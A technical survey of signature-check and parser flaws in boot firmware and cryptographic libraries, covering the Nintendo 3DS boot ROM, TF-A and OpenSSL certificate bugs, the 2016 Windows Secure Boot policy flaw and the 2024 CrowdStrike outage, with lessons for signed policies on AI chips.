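The major libraries did better in a test by Kozyreva and Hoque, who tried 30,000 altered blocks on 48 implementations, mostly versions from an earlier study. Recent versions of OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS accepted nothing they should have refused. The researchers found one new error, in LibTomCrypt, which accepted a block without its first zero byte. They do not claim that this allows forgery. The experiment probably missed some errors, because it was also a test of AI-written code. A small OpenAI model wrote the 1,500 scripts that generated the blocks, and only 17.5% of the scripts did exactly what the researchers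 had specified.

### Flaws in read-only memory

Firefox's developers could release a corrected NSS within days. The 3DS flaw was in the boot ROM of every console Nintendo had sold, and Nintendo can't replace the ROM with an update. Revocation doesn't help either, because Boot9 itself would have to reject the revoked firmware. The ROM can also load firmware from a game cartridge, probably for factory setup or repairs. It used the same faulty check there, so even a console with fully updated firmware was open to attack.

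Manufacturers put the first boot program in ROM so that attackers can't change it, but then the manufacturers can't change it either. MITRE's *CWE-1310*, an entry in a catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, describes two partial solutions. A chip can load signed corrections to its ROM each time it starts, or the manufacturer can store a few small corrections in fuses, which are one-time switches on the chip. However, MITRE notes that some of the code that checks a correction's signature can never be patched, and the 3DS's flaw was in its signature check.

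Several boot ROM flaws came to light in 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports one that lets an attacker run code in the boot ROM of two generations of Apple chips. At the Black Hat Asia conference, Kozlov and Anufrienko presented another in a Qualcomm boot ROM. Its check on the size and address of incoming data combined the conditions with the wrong logical operator. OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability* says that existing devices cannot be fixed and that Qualcomm plans a fix for future chips.

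Both attacks require physical access. For a phone, this mostly limits the danger to theft, seizure and dishonest repair shops. The requirement did not protect the 3DS, because the people who wanted to run their own firmware owned the consoles.

A ROM intended for data centres has also had a flaw. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for a *root of trust*, the component that a chip's other security checks depend on, and its developers intend it for any device in a cloud platform. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes an error in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of the Caliptra ROM. An attacker who already controls certain other firmware on the chip can change an update after the ROM verifies it and before the ROM loads it. The chip still reports the hash of the verified version, so an outside party relying on that hash would not notice the change. The error is in timing and address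 checking rather than parsing, and it is harder to exploit than the 3DS flaw, but any chip manufactured with the faulty ROM may keep it for life.

Part of the signature check will always be permanent, so a chip designer has to decide how much code to put in that part. Boot9 needed to support only one key size, one hash function and one signer, so after the RSA calculation it could have done the entire check by comparing 256 bytes.

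## X.509 certificates in boot firmware and cryptographic libraries

Boot9 failed on a 256-byte signature block. Many other boot chains read whole X.509 certificates, which are usually longer and contain nested fields of varying length, so there is more to get wrong. A program also has to read part of every certificate before it can verify the signature, and who can exploit a mistake depends largely on how much it reads before that check.

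### Why boot chains use certificates

A chip could hold one permanent public key and accept only firmware signed with the matching private key. Every supplier would then have to send each new version to the chip's manufacturer for signing. With certificates, the manufacturer signs each supplier's public key once, and the supplier signs its own releases. The chip uses its permanent key to check the certificate, and the key in the certificate to check the firmware.

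Certificates can also carry instructions for the boot program, which makes such a certificate a small signed policy. Trusted Firmware-A (TF-A), the open-source reference firmware for Arm processors, reads several values from *extensions*, the extra fields in a certificate. One is a hash that TF-A uses to check the next certificate in the chain. Another is a security counter that lets TF-A prevent rollback by refusing older versions.

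### What a program has to read first

An X.509 certificate is a DER sequence containing a body, the name of a signature algorithm, and the signature. The body contains the names, dates, public key and extensions, and the signature covers only the body. To check the signature, a program needs to know where the body ends, which algorithm to use and what the signature is. If it already knows whose key to use, it can treat the body as a plain string of bytes until the check has passed.

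Libraries often read much more than that. *X.509DoS* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of certificates that crash or stall software, reports that parsing typically comes before signature verification. An attacker can therefore change one field in a genuine certificate. This invalidates the signature, but the altered field can trigger a parser flaw before the library checks the signature.

### Two readings of one certificate

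In December 2022, Demi Marie Obenour of Invisible Things Lab reported a flaw in TF-A's certificate parser (CVE-2022-47630). The flaw affected versions 1.2 to 2.8 and could make the parser read memory past the end of a certificate.

Trusted Firmware-A's *Advisory TFV-10 (CVE-2022-47630)* traces the flaw to two functions that read the same extensions. `cert_parse()` goes through the certificate and checks that its fields fit. When the boot code later needs a particular extension, `get_ext()` goes through the extensions again. Both use functions from Mbed TLS, a cryptographic library for small devices. These library functions report an error if an item is too long for the space available, but `get_ext()` ignored the errors because its developers assumed that `cert_parse()` had already ruled them out.

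The two functions checked an item's length against different limits. Suppose an extension is 10 bytes long, but an item inside it has a stated length of 50 bytes, and 200 bytes of the certificate's body remain. `cert_parse()` would have accepted the item because it checked the length against the space left in the body, while Mbed TLS would have reported an error because `get_ext()` checked it against the space left in the extension.

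After such an error, Mbed TLS does not guarantee anything about the position and length it leaves behind. `get_ext()` had the correct limit and received a correct error, but it ignored the error and kept using those values. It then read from places that `cert_parse()` had never checked, possibly beyond the certificate.

The function `auth_nvctr()`, which reads the security counter, had a related bug. It did not check that the buffer was long enough before reading at most six bytes, so it could read up to six bytes past the end of the buffer.

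The maintainers announced the fixes on January 16, 2023. Bailleux (2023), in *CVE-2022-47630 Trusted Firmware-A*, lists four patches. One rejects extra data after the extensions, one validates the extensions properly, and one adds the missing check in `auth_nvctr()`. The remaining patch, which requires at least one extension, fixes no vulnerability itself, but one of the others depends on it. A parser could avoid the problem by recording each extension's location on the first pass, so that no later function has to parse the certificate again.

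### Why the published code was safe

The maintainers concluded that nobody could exploit the flaw in the published version of TF-A. All of TF-A's standard chains of trust verify a certificate's signature before calling `get_ext()`, so an attacker without a signing key cannot get a malformed certificate to the faulty code. The boot code also uses the function's results only to obtain a hash, signature details or the counter. It never writes to memory outside the certificate, so the flaw cannot corrupt memory.

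Device makers often adapt TF-A, however, and the maintainers expect the flaw to be reachable before authentication in two kinds of adapted code:

- a custom chain of trust that checks the security counter before the signature
- a custom authentication method that calls `get_ext()` before it checks the signature

A developer could easily make the mistake of checking the counter before verifying the signature, because comparing two numbers takes much less work and it is reasonable to want to reject old firmware early. The result would still only be an out-of-bounds read. According to the Trusted Firmware-A project, this could touch memory where reading has dangerous side effects, or leak information as part of a more complex attack.

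The maintainers' reasoning is convincing for their own code, but it is less useful to buyers of finished devices, who usually can't see the order of the checks. The advisory names no product with either risky order, but it also doesn't mention a survey of products.

Checking the signature first does not stop attackers who hold signing keys. This hardly matters if they could already sign malicious firmware, but it matters more when a key has limited authority. A supplier whose key is valid for only one component could sign a malformed certificate to attack the program that reads it, and that program controls everything that loads later. An AI chip would have this problem if it accepted certificates from several organisations, each with authority over a different part of its policy.

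### Certificates that stall the reader

TF-A's developers wrote their own certificate parser on top of a few Mbed TLS functions. Many other programs pass the whole certificate to a library such as OpenSSL, so a flaw in the library affects every program that uses it this way.

In March 2022 OpenSSL's developers fixed CVE-2022-0778, an endless loop in a function that calculates square roots. A certificate needs square roots because an elliptic-curve public key is a point with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, that satisfy

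y² = x³ + ax + b (modulo p)

where *a*, *b* and *p* are numbers that define the curve. To save space, a certificate can store *x* and a single bit that shows which of two possible values of *y* is correct. The parser then has to find *y* by taking a square root modulo *p*. For example, the square roots of 2 modulo 7 are 3 and 4, because 9 and 16 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

The usual method works only if *p* is prime. One step squares a number repeatedly until the result is 1, which may never happen if *p* is not prime. X.509 allows a certificate to define its own curve, including *p*, so an attacker could supply a value that is not prime. OpenSSL (2022) rated the flaw High and noted that certificates are parsed before their signatures are verified.

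Botan, another cryptographic library, had fixed much the same fault six years earlier. Botan's *Security Advisories* lists that fault, which a fuzzer found, as CVE-2016-2194. Google's BoringSSL still had the faulty square-root function in 2022, but its certificate parser could not reach the loop, according to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2022).

Shi and colleagues, at Alibaba Group and Indiana University, searched systematically for such problems and identified ten kinds of denial-of-service risk in the arithmetic, ASN.1 and certificate code of cryptographic libraries. They wrote a tool that generates a certificate to test for each risk. The tool can also edit single fields while keeping the DER encoding valid, so that the library doesn't reject the certificate as badly encoded.

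The researchers tested selected versions of OpenSSL, Botan, Bouncy Castle, Crypto++, GnuTLS and phpseclib. They also tested a library from Apple, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Oscar-winning bug for macOS/iOS! An encrypted email causes the device to crash* (2025). They found 18 new vulnerabilities and 12 known ones. The new ones were in six libraries, according to their slides.

Researchers demonstrated two denial-of-service attacks that used crafted certificates to stall a parser. In the first, they sent the certificates to a website that used Botan and asked visitors for certificates. Each one kept a processor core fully busy, and after enough of them nobody else could reach the site. In the second, they emailed a crafted certificate chain to a Mac. The Mail app stored the certificates and triggered their validation without the user opening the message. This stalled the system-wide certificate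 validation service, and the problem persisted after a restart because the certificates were still on the computer.

These results show that the problem is common in general-purpose libraries, but they don't measure how common it is in firmware. The study did not include Mbed TLS or wolfSSL, which are designed for small devices. The effect could be worse in a boot chain. An administrator can stop a stuck program on a server, but nothing is running underneath a boot program to stop it. A hardware timer may restart the machine, but it will then read the same certificate and get stuck again.

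A library can avoid the endless loop with the standard check that *p* is prime, but that check can itself take a great deal of computation. Botan made the check when it read a curve but set no upper limit on the size of *p*, so it could end up testing a number thousands of bits long. Botan's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34703, by limiting the size of *p*.

Another Botan flaw, CVE-2024-34702, involved *name constraints*, an extension that limits the names for which a certificate authority can issue certificates. Botan compared every name in a certificate with every constraint. In the example in Botan's advisory *GHSA-5gg9-hqpr-r58j* (2024), checking a certificate with about 32,000 names against an issuer with about 32,000 constraints required roughly a billion comparisons and took several minutes. As part of the fix, Botan now verifies every signature up to a trusted root before it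 checks constraints.

The order in which a program verifies the chain also matters. If it starts at the end farthest from its trusted key, it has to use keys from certificates it has not yet verified. An attacker could put an enormous RSA key in one of those certificates, and CERT/CC has warned that verifying signatures with such keys can consume large amounts of resources. If the program starts from its trusted key, every other key it uses comes from a certificate it has already verified.

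### Memory corruption in OpenSSL

Other certificate flaws corrupt memory, which is more dangerous than a stall. In November 2022, OpenSSL (2022) described CVE-2022-3602, another flaw in the code that checks name constraints. A crafted email address in a certificate could let an attacker write four bytes of their choice past the end of a buffer.

This flaw was harder to reach than the endless loop because OpenSSL checks name constraints after the signatures in the chain. An attacker needed a certificate authority to sign the malicious certificate, or an application that kept verifying the certificate after failing to find a trusted issuer. The developers first announced the flaw as Critical because such overflows may allow an attacker to run code remotely. They had lowered it to High by the time of release, according to OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022).

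The buffer overflow in OpenSSL was easy to find. *OpenSSL X.509 Email Address 4-byte Buffer Overflow (CVE-2022-3602)* (Böck, 2022) includes a fuzzing program of about ten lines that exposed it. OpenSSL's developers could have run a similar test before release.

In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed 12 flaws at once, all reported by the security company Aisle Research (Mraz, 2026, *OpenSSL Security Advisory*). Seven were in code that handles ASN.1 data. The most serious was CVE-2025-15467, in the parser for CMS, a message format that developed from PKCS#7. An encrypted CMS message includes an *initialization vector*, a value needed to start decryption. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. A value that was too long overflowed the buffer before any authentication, so an attacker needed no key.

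The January notice listed one type of encrypted message as vulnerable. Two weeks later Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix, an embedded Linux company, reported that a second type was too, and the project corrected the advisory in February (Mraz, 2026, *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*). A firmware developer who read only the first version might have wrongly concluded that a product was safe.

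CVE-2025-11187 illustrates the risk of reading input before verifying it. A PKCS#12 file, which usually stores private keys, can contain a code for detecting changes to the file, and it also specifies the length of the key needed to check that code. OpenSSL used this length without checking that it fit in a 64-byte buffer, so a malicious file could overflow the buffer while OpenSSL was checking the file for tampering.

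Three other flaws in the batch were *type confusions*. Some ASN.1 fields can hold any type of value, such as a string, a sequence or a true-or-false value. OpenSSL stores the value with its type, but the code in these three places assumed a type without checking. If the code expected a string and the field held something else, the code could treat an unrelated number as the string's address.

Mraz rates all three Low because they would only crash the program. For one of them, CVE-2026-22795, the false address is always between 0 and 255. Most modern operating systems leave those addresses unmapped, so any access causes a crash. Boot firmware may have real memory there, and the same mistake could then make the firmware read the wrong data and continue. A severity rating for ordinary applications therefore does not necessarily apply to firmware.

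The flaws closest to UEFI Secure Boot are in OpenSSL's code for PKCS#7, the signature format that Secure Boot uses. One is CVE-2026-22796, a type confusion from the January batch, and the more serious one is CVE-2026-45447, from June. A signed PKCS#7 message lists the hash functions it uses. If that list was present but empty, OpenSSL could free memory that still belonged to the program requesting the signature check. OpenSSL (2026) warned that the program might then crash, corrupt its memory or possibly run an attacker's code.

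EDK II includes OpenSSL and uses it to check Secure Boot signatures. Firmware uses only part of the library, often in an old version, and may reject a malformed file before it reaches OpenSSL, so a PC is not necessarily vulnerable to every OpenSSL flaw. The table shows what firmware would have to do for each flaw to affect it.

| OpenSSL flaw | What went wrong | Before the signature check? | Relevant to firmware that |
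|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-0778 | Endless loop on an unsuitable curve | Yes | lets certificates define their own curves |
| CVE-2022-3602 | Overflow from an email address | No | checks name constraints on email addresses |
| CVE-2025-15467 | Overflow from an initialization vector | Yes, before any authentication | accepts encrypted CMS messages |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Type of a value not checked | During it | checks PKCS#7 signatures |
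| CVE-2026-45447 | Memory freed too early after an empty list | During it | checks PKCS#7 signatures |

An ordinary Secure Boot check does not need to decrypt a CMS message, so CVE-2025-15467 probably does not affect it. The flaw could affect a chip that received encrypted policies, because the chip would have to read the encryption settings before decrypting the policy, and a signature inside the encrypted part would not protect those settings.

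### Parsers that disagree

Two parsers can also read the same certificate differently without either crashing. Tatschner and Peters (2024), in *ParsEval*, measured how often libraries disagree about certificates. They chose six of 34 libraries and ran each one's parser on 186,576,846 certificates collected from actual use. They found large differences in the parsers' error codes and an anomaly in wolfSSL's parser.

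According to Fraunhofer AISEC, where Tatschner works, OpenSSL was the most lenient and accepted nearly all the certificates. Mbed TLS and wolfSSL were the strictest and rejected a large percentage. Go's standard library rejected logical errors such as malformed domain names.

Strict parsing is generally good in a boot chain, but it can cause problems when certificates are tested with a more lenient parser. For example, if a manufacturer creates and tests its certificates with OpenSSL but its devices read them with Mbed TLS, a slightly malformed certificate could pass every test at the factory and then stop the devices from starting. The manufacturer can avoid this by testing each certificate with the parser its devices use.

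Some of these disagreements are harmless, such as when a library rejected a certificate because it did not support the certificate's algorithm. The method also misses some disagreements, because error codes show whether a parser accepted a certificate but not what values it read. Two parsers that accept the same certificate but extract different hashes from it would appear to agree. This case is more dangerous, as with the old shims, where the revocation check and the signature check used different lengths.

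A single parser can misread a valid certificate too. Name constraints can include a list of permitted names and a list of excluded ones. For example, a company's certificate authority might be allowed to certify any name under example.com except those under payments.example.com. If both lists were present, Botan checked only the permitted names (CVE-2024-39312), so it would have accepted a certificate for payments.example.com. No memory error occurs, and every signature is valid. A policy for an AI chip might well take the same form, with a general permission and a list of exceptions. A parser that missed the exceptions would let the operator do things the signer meant to forbid.

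### Is ASN.1 to blame?

ASN.1 has a poor reputation among security researchers. In an older paper, the security company IOActive called ASN.1's BER encoding tricky to parse and noted that an earlier testing project, PROTOS, had found many vulnerabilities. According to Red Hot Cyber, Shi and colleagues attribute the weakness of cryptographic libraries partly to complex encodings and partly to arithmetic on very large numbers, which few other programs need.

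Individually, though, most of these flaws look like ordinary programming mistakes. TF-A's developers ignored error codes. OpenSSL's developers copied an initialization vector without checking its length, a mistake they could have made with any format that has variable-length fields. The overflow in CVE-2022-3602 was in code that decodes international characters in email addresses, not in the ASN.1 parser, and a very basic test would have found it.

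The format still affects how many chances programmers have to make such mistakes. TF-A's two functions could be inconsistent because ASN.1 nests items inside one another, so a programmer might check each length against any of several limits. The type confusions were possible because some fields can hold any type. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also includes CVE-2026-34180, an out-of-bounds read caused by items longer than 2 gigabytes. ASN.1 allows items of that size, although no boot certificate needs them.

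The best evidence that complexity matters comes from comparing OpenSSL with BoringSSL in 2022. Both libraries had the same arithmetic bug, but it was harmless in BoringSSL because its certificate parser never passed an untrusted curve to the faulty function.

Careful programming can also make parsing ASN.1 fairly safe. *Journey to a RTE-free X.509 parser* (Ebalard, Mouy and Benadjila, 2019) describes a parser in C that is free of runtime errors, and *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* (Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025) presents mathematically verified software for validating certificates. But most boot chains need only part of X.509. A web browser has to accept certificates from many authorities, while a device maker usually controls both its certificates and the program that reads them. The maker can choose one curve, one hash function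 and a short list of extensions, and have the boot program reject any certificate that contains anything else.

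## Valid policies read wrongly: Windows Secure Boot in 2016 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Windows reads signed policies as it starts, and these are the closest precedent for a signed policy on an AI chip. In 2016 the researchers my123 and slipstream showed that Microsoft had signed several policies that older versions of Windows misread. An attacker could use one of these policies to make a machine run boot code that Microsoft had never approved, even though the policy's signature was genuine and no memory error occurred. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of detection rules that its software misread, and millions of Windows machines crashed.

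### What a Secure Boot policy contains

The owner of an ordinary PC can usually turn Secure Boot off in the firmware settings. Microsoft did not allow this on some other devices, including phones, the HoloLens headset and tablets with Windows RT, a version of Windows for ARM processors. It still needed exceptions on these devices for development and refurbishment, and it made them through Secure Boot policies (slipstream, 2016).

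A policy is a binary file inside a signed ASN.1 blob. The firmware starts the Windows boot manager, which reads the policy very early and then loads Windows. The policy is normally stored in a firmware variable that only boot programs can change, and Microsoft had signed a few small programs that could put one there. The boot manager accepts a policy only if its signature matches a certificate in db, the firmware's allow list. In practice, only Microsoft could sign one.

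Policies contain two kinds of rules. *BCD rules* override the Boot Configuration Data, a set of start-up options stored on the disk. *Registry rules* configure the policy itself and other parts of the boot process. For example, one changes which certificates Windows accepts for one type of program, and another turns off the check for expired certificates when someone reinstalls a phone's software.

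One start-up option, *test-signing*, lets developers run code signed with their own certificates. An attacker could use it to run malicious code, so Windows normally forbids it under Secure Boot. The boot manager enforces this ban through BCD rules in its built-in default policy, which it uses only if it finds no other valid policy. A valid policy without those rules therefore lifts the ban.

### Tying a policy to one device

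Microsoft did sign some policies that allow test-signing, which it called Retail Device Unlock policies. It intended each one for a single device, identified by the first 64 bits of a hash of a random number from the device's firmware. The boot manager refused to load a policy that contained a different identifier. There are about 18 billion billion possible 64-bit identifiers, so a policy made for one phone would practically never match another.

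Tying each policy to a single device seems to have worked. The researcher slipstream had several unlocking policies for Windows phones that differed only in their identifiers and signatures, and each worked on only one phone.

However, the boot manager compared identifiers only if the policy contained one, so a policy without an identifier was valid on every device. This was convenient when Microsoft wanted a policy to apply everywhere, but it made the system depend on Microsoft never signing a permissive policy without an identifier.

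### Supplemental policies

While developing Windows 10 version 1607, Microsoft added *supplemental* policies, which contain settings to add to a base policy and conditions for adding them, such as the presence of a particular "activation" policy. The new boot manager loads the base policy first, then reads any supplemental policies from a disk partition, checks their conditions and merges in their settings.

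A supplemental policy had no device identifier, and it had no BCD rules because the base policy would supply them. This was harmless as long as the file was used as intended. But an attacker could install it as the base policy, and boot managers from version 1511 and earlier could not recognise the new type.

| What the file contains | Boot manager from version 1511 or earlier | Boot manager from the finished version 1607 |
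|---|---|---|
| A valid Microsoft signature | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Conditions for merging | Does not know them and ignores them | Recognises a supplemental policy and refuses to load it as the main one |
| No device identifier | Treats the policy as valid on any device | Does not get this far |
| No BCD rules | Lifts the ban on test-signing | Does not get this far |

With test-signing on, an attacker could load their own driver into Windows. They could also turn test-signing on for the boot manager, which would then run a boot program signed with their own certificate, allowing them to install a bootkit.

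The Windows boot manager read every byte of the signed policy correctly but misinterpreted it, treating a missing rule as permission. The error resembles the Botan flaw, in which the library applied a list of permitted names but missed the exceptions.

Nobody could have found this fault by testing the old boot manager when Microsoft released it, because no supplemental policies existed yet. The old boot manager became vulnerable when Microsoft signed the first one. To catch the problem, Microsoft would have had to test each new kind of policy on every boot manager whose signature was still valid, in every place where an attacker could install the file. Microsoft apparently overlooked this even for its current software, since the boot manager in some development builds of version 1607 also accepted supplemental policies as main ones. According to slipstream, build 14361 lacked the check and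 build 14381 had it.

The issuer of an X.509 certificate can mark an extension as critical, and software that does not recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate. Microsoft could not add such a mark to its policies afterwards, because old boot managers would have ignored the mark too. But it could have used a check that they already made, by putting an identifier that matched no real device in every supplemental policy. Old boot managers would have refused these policies, and Microsoft could have programmed the new boot manager to ignore that field. Microsoft could also have made old boot managers reject supplemental policies by signing them with a certificate that those boot managers did not trust.

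### Three rounds of fixes

The researchers reported the problem in March or April 2016. Microsoft at first declined to fix it, then changed its mind and paid them a reward.

Microsoft (2016) released its first fix, MS16-094, on July 12 and gave the flaw the number CVE-2016-3287. The update put affected policies on a deny list separate from dbx. The list covered most but not all of the policies, according to slipstream. The boot manager from version 1607 checked policies against the list, but those from version 1511 and earlier had no code to do so. An attacker could therefore put back an older boot manager, which still had a valid signature, and install the policy as before.

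Microsoft (2016) responded on August 9 with MS16-100, an update for CVE-2016-3320 that revoked boot managers instead of policies by adding 64 hashes to dbx. The researcher compared the hashes with several boot managers and found no match. He suspected that Microsoft had revoked only obscure ones, though he admitted that he might have checked the wrong hash. Microsoft's support article *MS16-100* (2016) offers some support for his suspicion, because it refers to the blocked boot manager as the one from "TP5", Technical Preview 5 of Windows Server 2016, a test release that few people would have had.

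The third update, MS16-140, came on November 8. Microsoft (2016) describes it as revoking affected boot policies in the firmware. Some firmware gave only "baseline" protection, and the owner might need an update from the manufacturer to get "enhanced" protection. MS16-140 may not have concerned the same flaw as the earlier updates. Microsoft gave the flaw a new number, CVE-2016-7247, did not mention supplemental policies, and listed the flaw as not publicly disclosed, although slipstream had published his account three months earlier.

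Blocking the policies looks better than blocking the boot managers, because Microsoft had signed only a limited number of policies, while every Windows release since Windows 8 had brought new boot managers. But it works only if the attacker cannot replace the component that checks the list of blocked policies. The July update failed because the boot manager did the checking, and the attacker could choose which boot manager to use.

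### Why old boot managers were hard to revoke

The researchers argued that Microsoft could never revoke every boot manager older than a certain version, because doing so would break installation discs, recovery partitions and backups.

According to Microsoft, the set of Microsoft certificates in PC firmware had stayed the same since Windows 8. Demirkapi (2024), in *Booting With Caution*, says the Windows Production certificate of 2011 is the one that covers the boot manager. Firmware therefore still accepted old boot managers, and removing the certificate would have blocked the current one too.

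Demirkapi also points out that updates to db and dbx usually only add entries, so an attacker can't normally roll either list back to an older version. The boot manager that read the policies had no equivalent protection, such as a minimum version number stored in the firmware.

The prediction was right about the disruption, but revocation on this scale was possible. In 2023 Microsoft began to revoke old boot managers because of a different flaw, CVE-2023-24932. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* warns that recovery and installation media will need updating, and that a machine that fails to start afterwards may not be recoverable from existing media.

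Part of that effort combines a policy that blocks vulnerable boot managers with a lock in the firmware. According to Microsoft's guidance, if the lock is in place and someone has removed the policy, the boot manager will not start. This default is safer than the one in 2016, when a missing rule meant permission. It is also less convenient, because the lock stops existing Windows media from starting until someone updates it. Microsoft therefore recommends letting users choose when to turn on the lock.

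### Which devices were affected

Microsoft played down the researchers' report in a statement printed in SecurityWeek's *Secure Boot Vulnerability Exposes Windows Devices to Attacks*. It claimed that the technique did not apply to desktop or enterprise PCs, required both physical access and administrator rights on ARM and RT devices, and did not compromise encryption. The researchers claimed that the attack worked on every type of Windows device.

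Microsoft's own bulletins from July and August are closer to the researchers' account. Both list ordinary 64-bit Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 as affected, along with Windows Server 2012, and both state that an attacker needs either administrator rights or physical access. They also warn that an attacker could bypass the Secure Boot check that BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on, and suggest protecting BitLocker with a PIN.

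The statement may still have been accurate in a narrow sense. It referred to "the jailbreak technique", and the researchers' published files were for unlocking Windows RT, which my123 had tested on a Surface RT tablet. But a PC owner would have been wrong to conclude from it that PCs did not need the updates.

Owners of locked tablets probably had the strongest reason to use the published files, since PC owners who wanted to run other software could turn Secure Boot off. The tablet owners already had physical access and administrator rights, like the 3DS owners who wanted to run their own firmware.

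### A design flaw or a leaked key?

The write-up called the policies "golden keys" and addressed the FBI, which had asked Apple earlier that year for a weakened version of the iPhone's software. In it, slipstream argued that if Microsoft could not keep its own means of unlocking devices safe, governments should not demand similar ones. Many journalists used the phrase. Threatpost reported the leak in *Microsoft Mistakenly Leaks Secure Boot Key*.

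Adam Shostack, who wrote a book on threat modelling, disagreed. He answers the title question of *What does the MS Secure Boot Issue teach us about key escrow?* with "Nothing." As far as he could tell, no keys had been released. He calls the policy system "an authorization system with a design flaw" and adds that a "golden key" normally means one that unlocks people's communications.

Shostack's description is more accurate, and the difference affects the repair. With a leaked signing key, an attacker could write and sign any policy, and Microsoft would have to replace the matching certificate in every machine. In 2016 attackers had only files that Microsoft had already signed, so Microsoft could in principle block those files and keep its key. But slipstream was right about the practical effect, because a permissive policy with no device identifier works much like a key that fits every device,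 and anyone can copy it.

Besides guarding the key, the policy signer therefore has to track what each signed file would permit if an attacker installed it on a different device, in a different place or under older software.

### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's failure happened in the operating system, not in boot firmware. It is still relevant because highly privileged code on customers' machines read a file of rules sent by the vendor.

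CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for signs of an attack, partly through a driver in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike tests each new version at length, which is too slow for new kinds of attack, so it sends detection rules separately in *channel files*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as "configuration data" and "not code or a kernel driver". Falcon's Content Interpreter reads the rules and compares them with activity on the machine.

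In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule type's definition specified 21 fields, but the code gave the interpreter only 20 values.

The mismatch went unnoticed for about five months because CrowdStrike's automated tests and the first rules it released all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter does not need to look up the field's value.

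On July 19, CrowdStrike released two new rules in Channel File 291, and one of them had a real condition in the 21st field. The interpreter looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20 addresses, so it treated whatever came next in memory as an address and tried to read from it. The code checked that the address was not zero, but nothing checked that the list had a 21st entry. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms from customers' crash reports that CrowdStrike's driver read out of bounds.

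CrowdStrike also had a program, the Content Validator, that checked each channel file before release. It approved this one because it relied on the same 21-field definition and did not check how many fields the interpreter actually received. Running each new rule through the interpreter before release would have exposed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike has since added more testing of this kind.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a hearing on the outage, Representative Eric Swalwell mentions grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems. He also cites an estimate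 by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage cost $5.4 billion. By July 29, 2024, about 99% of the Windows machines with CrowdStrike's software were online again.

### How CrowdStrike authenticated the file

Channel File 291 was not a signed policy blob in the strict sense. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), the software downloads each channel file and its SHA-256 hash over an encrypted connection, accepting only a specific certificate from the server, and checks the file against the hash. It then stores the hash in a protected place and repeats the check each time before loading the file from disk. CrowdStrike does not list a digital signature on the file itself among these protections.

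A signature would not have prevented the outage, because CrowdStrike made the file, meant to send it, and would have signed it.

A signature stays with the file, so a device can check it without a connection to the vendor, but it does not prevent rollback. A stored hash matches only one version of a file, so if an attacker put back an older, genuine channel file, the check should fail unless they could also change the stored hash. A similar record of the current policy might have made the Windows attack harder if old boot managers had checked it.

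CrowdStrike maintains that no attacker could have used the flaw to run code. The software used the value from the 21st field only as text to compare with a pattern, and the company found no path from there to a memory write. The rule engine also can't reserve memory, do general arithmetic or change its own instructions. CrowdStrike had an interest in this conclusion and was answering a public claim to the contrary, but its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that an outside review agreed.

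The explanation is plausible because GRUB2's configuration language is far more powerful, and one of its flaws existed only because scripts could define functions. A simple rule format reduces what an attacker can do with a bug, but here it did not stop an ordinary mistake from crashing the machine.

### Errors of meaning and errors of memory

In each case, two pieces of software interpreted the same file differently. CrowdStrike's definition had one more field than its code supplied, which led to a memory error. Microsoft's new boot manager recognised conditions that the old ones ignored, which led to a wrong decision but no memory error.

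A wrong decision is harder to detect than a crash. The CrowdStrike fault was obvious because the machines stopped, but a Windows machine with a supplemental policy in the wrong place would start normally and permit more than it should. As with the mismatched lengths in old shims, a fuzzer that looks for crashes would not have found this flaw, and a memory-safe language would not have prevented it.

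Memory errors are easier to fix, but the fix may leave open what the program should do when a value is missing. On July 25 CrowdStrike added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list. It also corrected the code to supply all 21 values and changed its build tools to compare the two numbers automatically. With only the first check, the rule would still have referred to a value that did not exist, and the interpreter would have needed a way to handle it. A memory-safe language would not settle the question either, since many such languages stop the program at an invalid index, and stopping a kernel driver can crash the whole machine.

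CrowdStrike's software could reasonably have skipped the faulty rule, because the machine would have missed one kind of attack but kept working. Skipping a rule that forbids something, however, permits what the rule forbids, as happened with the old Windows boot managers. The right response to an unreadable rule therefore depends on what the rule is for, and the designers of a policy format have to choose that response in advance.

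### Releasing files in stages

CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small group of machines first, then gradually to the rest, and customers can choose when to receive them. This should already have been standard practice. Swalwell said at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had caused similar crashes with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding a way to restore a working system automatically, and moving code out of the kernel.

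Microsoft has also moved some complex code out of its kernel, including the font parser. A crash outside the kernel usually stops one program instead of the whole machine. But security companies have reasons to keep their software in the kernel, where it starts earlier and is harder for an intruder with administrator rights to disable. David Weston of Microsoft told SecurityWeek that releasing updates gradually was the best way to prevent outages, and that whether software ran in the kernel mattered much less.

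Weston is probably right about honest mistakes by a vendor, since a bad file that reaches a thousand machines does far less damage than one that reaches millions. But gradual release would have done little against the Windows flaw, because an attacker could copy a supplemental policy and install it himself without Microsoft sending it to the machine.

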